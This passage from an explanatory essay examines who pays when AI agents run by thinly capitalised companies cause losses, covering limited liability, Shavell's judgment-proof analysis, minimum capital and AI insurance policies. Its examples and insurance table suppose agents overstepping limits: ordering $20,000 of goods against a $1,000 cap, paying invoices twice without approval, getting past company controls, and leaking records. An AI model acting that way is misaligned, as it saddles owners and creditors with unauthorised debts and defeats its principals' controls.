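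If a company has too little money to cover the harm it causes, that alone may not make its shareholders liable. *How to Count AIs* cites *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case in which a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to a company with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance, one of ten similar companies in which Carlton held shares. New York's highest court ruled that the company's inability to cover the injuries from its assets and insurance didn't by itself make Carlton personally liable.

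*How to Count AIs* also proposes a new type of company for AI agents to run, the "A-corp", whose human owners would have to identify themselves publicly. Any act an AI carried out with the company's digital key would count as the company's own. The company couldn't avoid the $20,000 sensor order by arguing that its agent had exceeded a private limit, but its owners would normally lose only the money they had invested.

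### The judgment-proof problem

Limiting the owner's loss can also make a large debt more likely. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of harm at that level of care, h the size of the harm and y the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. An injurer with assets below h minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so spends too little on care.

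Suppose the company's agent has a 10% chance each year of running up the $60,000 debt, and an $800 control would halve that chance. The control would reduce the average total loss by $3,000 a year, but it would save the owner only $500 (5% of $10,000), so an owner who cares only about the money would not buy it.

The owner may also run an agent that does more harm than good. Without the control, the agent causes an average loss of $6,000 a year, of which the owner bears $1,000 and other people bear $5,000. An owner who gains $2,000 a year from the agent will therefore keep it.

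Shavell found that the problem is milder when people have to pay only for harm they cause through carelessness. If buying the $800 control freed the owner from all liability, it would save $1,000 and be worth buying. But contract debts don't depend on fault, so the company owes for the sensors however carefully it supervised the agent.

*How to Count AIs* defends limited liability partly by arguing that making owners pay won't deter harm they had no practical way to prevent. This may be right about day-to-day supervision, but an owner who can't supervise an agent can still decide not to run it. The paper also predicts that AI agents will protect their company's assets, because they need money and computing power to pursue their goals. But an agent with $10,000 could lose no more than that, so it would have the same distorted incentive as its owner.

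### Creditors who can protect themselves

Suppliers and lenders can see that they are dealing with a limited company and can change their terms. Suppose a supplier thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will fail and pay only a sixth of what it owes. The supplier can make up for this risk, on average, by charging about $109 on credit for goods it would sell for $100 in cash, so the owner pays for limited liability through higher prices.

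Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, makes a similar argument about a firm's customers. If customers understand a product's risk, they will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer. Rules that force such firms to hold more money or insurance may then do more harm than good.

This reply is strong for a bank that can read the company's accounts before lending, but weaker for the five suppliers who each accept an order on the same day, because none of them knows about the other four. Creditors can also protect themselves at one another's expense. A lender that is owed $10,000 and has taken the company's cash as security gets all its money back, while the other creditors get nothing.

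Accident victims can't use these protections. The pedestrian in New York could not inspect the taxi company's accounts or charge it more for the risk of hitting him before the accident. The same is true of a person whose private records an agent leaks, or a business whose network it damages, if they have never dealt with the agent's company.

### Minimum capital, compulsory insurance and liability for those in control

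One remedy is to require a minimum of capital. Delaware doesn't require an owner to contribute anything to a limited liability company. If the law required $60,000, the owner in the example would have enough at stake to buy the $800 control. But the rule would also exclude someone with $10,000 whose agent produced $9,000 of benefits a year against an average loss of $6,000. Shavell shows that, for this reason, the best minimum in his model is always less than the full possible harm.

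Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, studied cases where people can influence the size of the harm but not its probability. They found that it could be best to bar people who can't pay from taking part in the activity. Their model may suit AI agents better in some respects, because a credit limit or a spending cap mainly reduces the size of a debt.

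With compulsory insurance, the owner pays for the average harm in advance. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, full cover for a 10% chance of a $60,000 loss costs $6,000 a year. If the insurer charges only $3,000 to companies with the $800 control, the owner will buy the control. But if the insurer can't tell who has it, everyone pays the same premium, and an owner with full insurance has even less reason to be careful than one with none.

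The law would have to require the purchase, because five sixths of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on creditors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from environmental cases that firms behave differently when they can't pay for the harm they cause, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. AI companies may have the same problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that AI legal services often come from young companies with little money, which may not take full account of the harm they could do to users.

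The law can also extend liability to whoever controls the company, such as its owner, a parent company or a lender. This works best if they have money and can supervise the agent. A parent company that sets the agent's permissions can supervise it, but a lender that sees only monthly accounts probably can't. Making that lender liable would help compensate victims but might do little to make the agent safer.

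### What insurers cover

Insurance can pay creditors as well as protect the owner. It works only if the policy covers the kind of loss that occurs, no exclusion applies, and the limit is high enough.

Several companies now sell policies for AI. Armilla (2026), which arranges insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, raised its maximum cover, including for autonomous agents, to $25 million per organisation in January 2026. A start-up called AIUC combines insurance with safety standards and audits, and charges less for safer agents, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. Bacudo (2026) reports that Cowbell considers how closely a business monitors its AI tools and how much authority they have. Audits and checks like these could help insurers reward careful owners, as Shavell's argument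 requires.

Cowbell's policy can apply when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or gets past the company's controls. The table, based on Bacudo's description, shows how the policy might apply to some of the losses an agent can cause.

| Loss | Likely cover |
|---|---|
| The agent pays an invoice twice without approval | Probably covered as a direct transaction loss |
| The agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up usage charges | Probably covered |
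| Thieves use the company's key to run AI models | Probably covered |
| The agent orders $20,000 of goods against a $1,000 limit | Unclear, because an unpaid debt may not count as a transaction loss |
| The agent signs a bad contract within its authority | Doubtful |
| The agent loses money on authorised trades | Not mentioned, so a principal should assume no cover |

Insurers have good reason not to cover ordinary trading losses. If a policy paid for them, the principal could keep the profits from risky trades and pass the losses to the insurer.

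Older types of policy may not fill these gaps. Cyber insurance usually requires a security event, such as a break-in. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), some insurers may not treat an agent's costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was working as designed. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. At the same ratio, a $50,000 policy would pay $5,000 towards the company's $60,000 debt, and its creditors would still lose $45,000.

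Businesses also commonly buy general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage but usually not ordinary contract debts. Insurers can use new standard exclusions to remove AI from this cover. One form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI from the part of a policy that deals with products and completed work. These exclusions make little difference to a supplier with an unpaid invoice, but they could leave an accident victim without compensation if the company has no other money.

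It is unclear how many insurers use AI exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but one of the people who wrote the exclusions didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Policies that don't mention AI may still cover losses related to it.

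The insurer Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. The exclusion defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions (quoted in Jones Day, 2026). A company with this exclusion could lose cover for a claim that its directors failed to supervise an agent. Insurance may also not cover promises a company makes in contracts. Armilla advises technology companies to ask their brokers whether their professional liability policies exclude the indemnities and guarantees they give customers.

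Insurers also have to consider whether many agents could fail at once. Normally, premiums from thousands of customers pay for the few who have a loss in any year. But if those customers all use the same AI model, one fault could produce thousands of claims in a day. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls this an obstacle to larger policies, but argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards.
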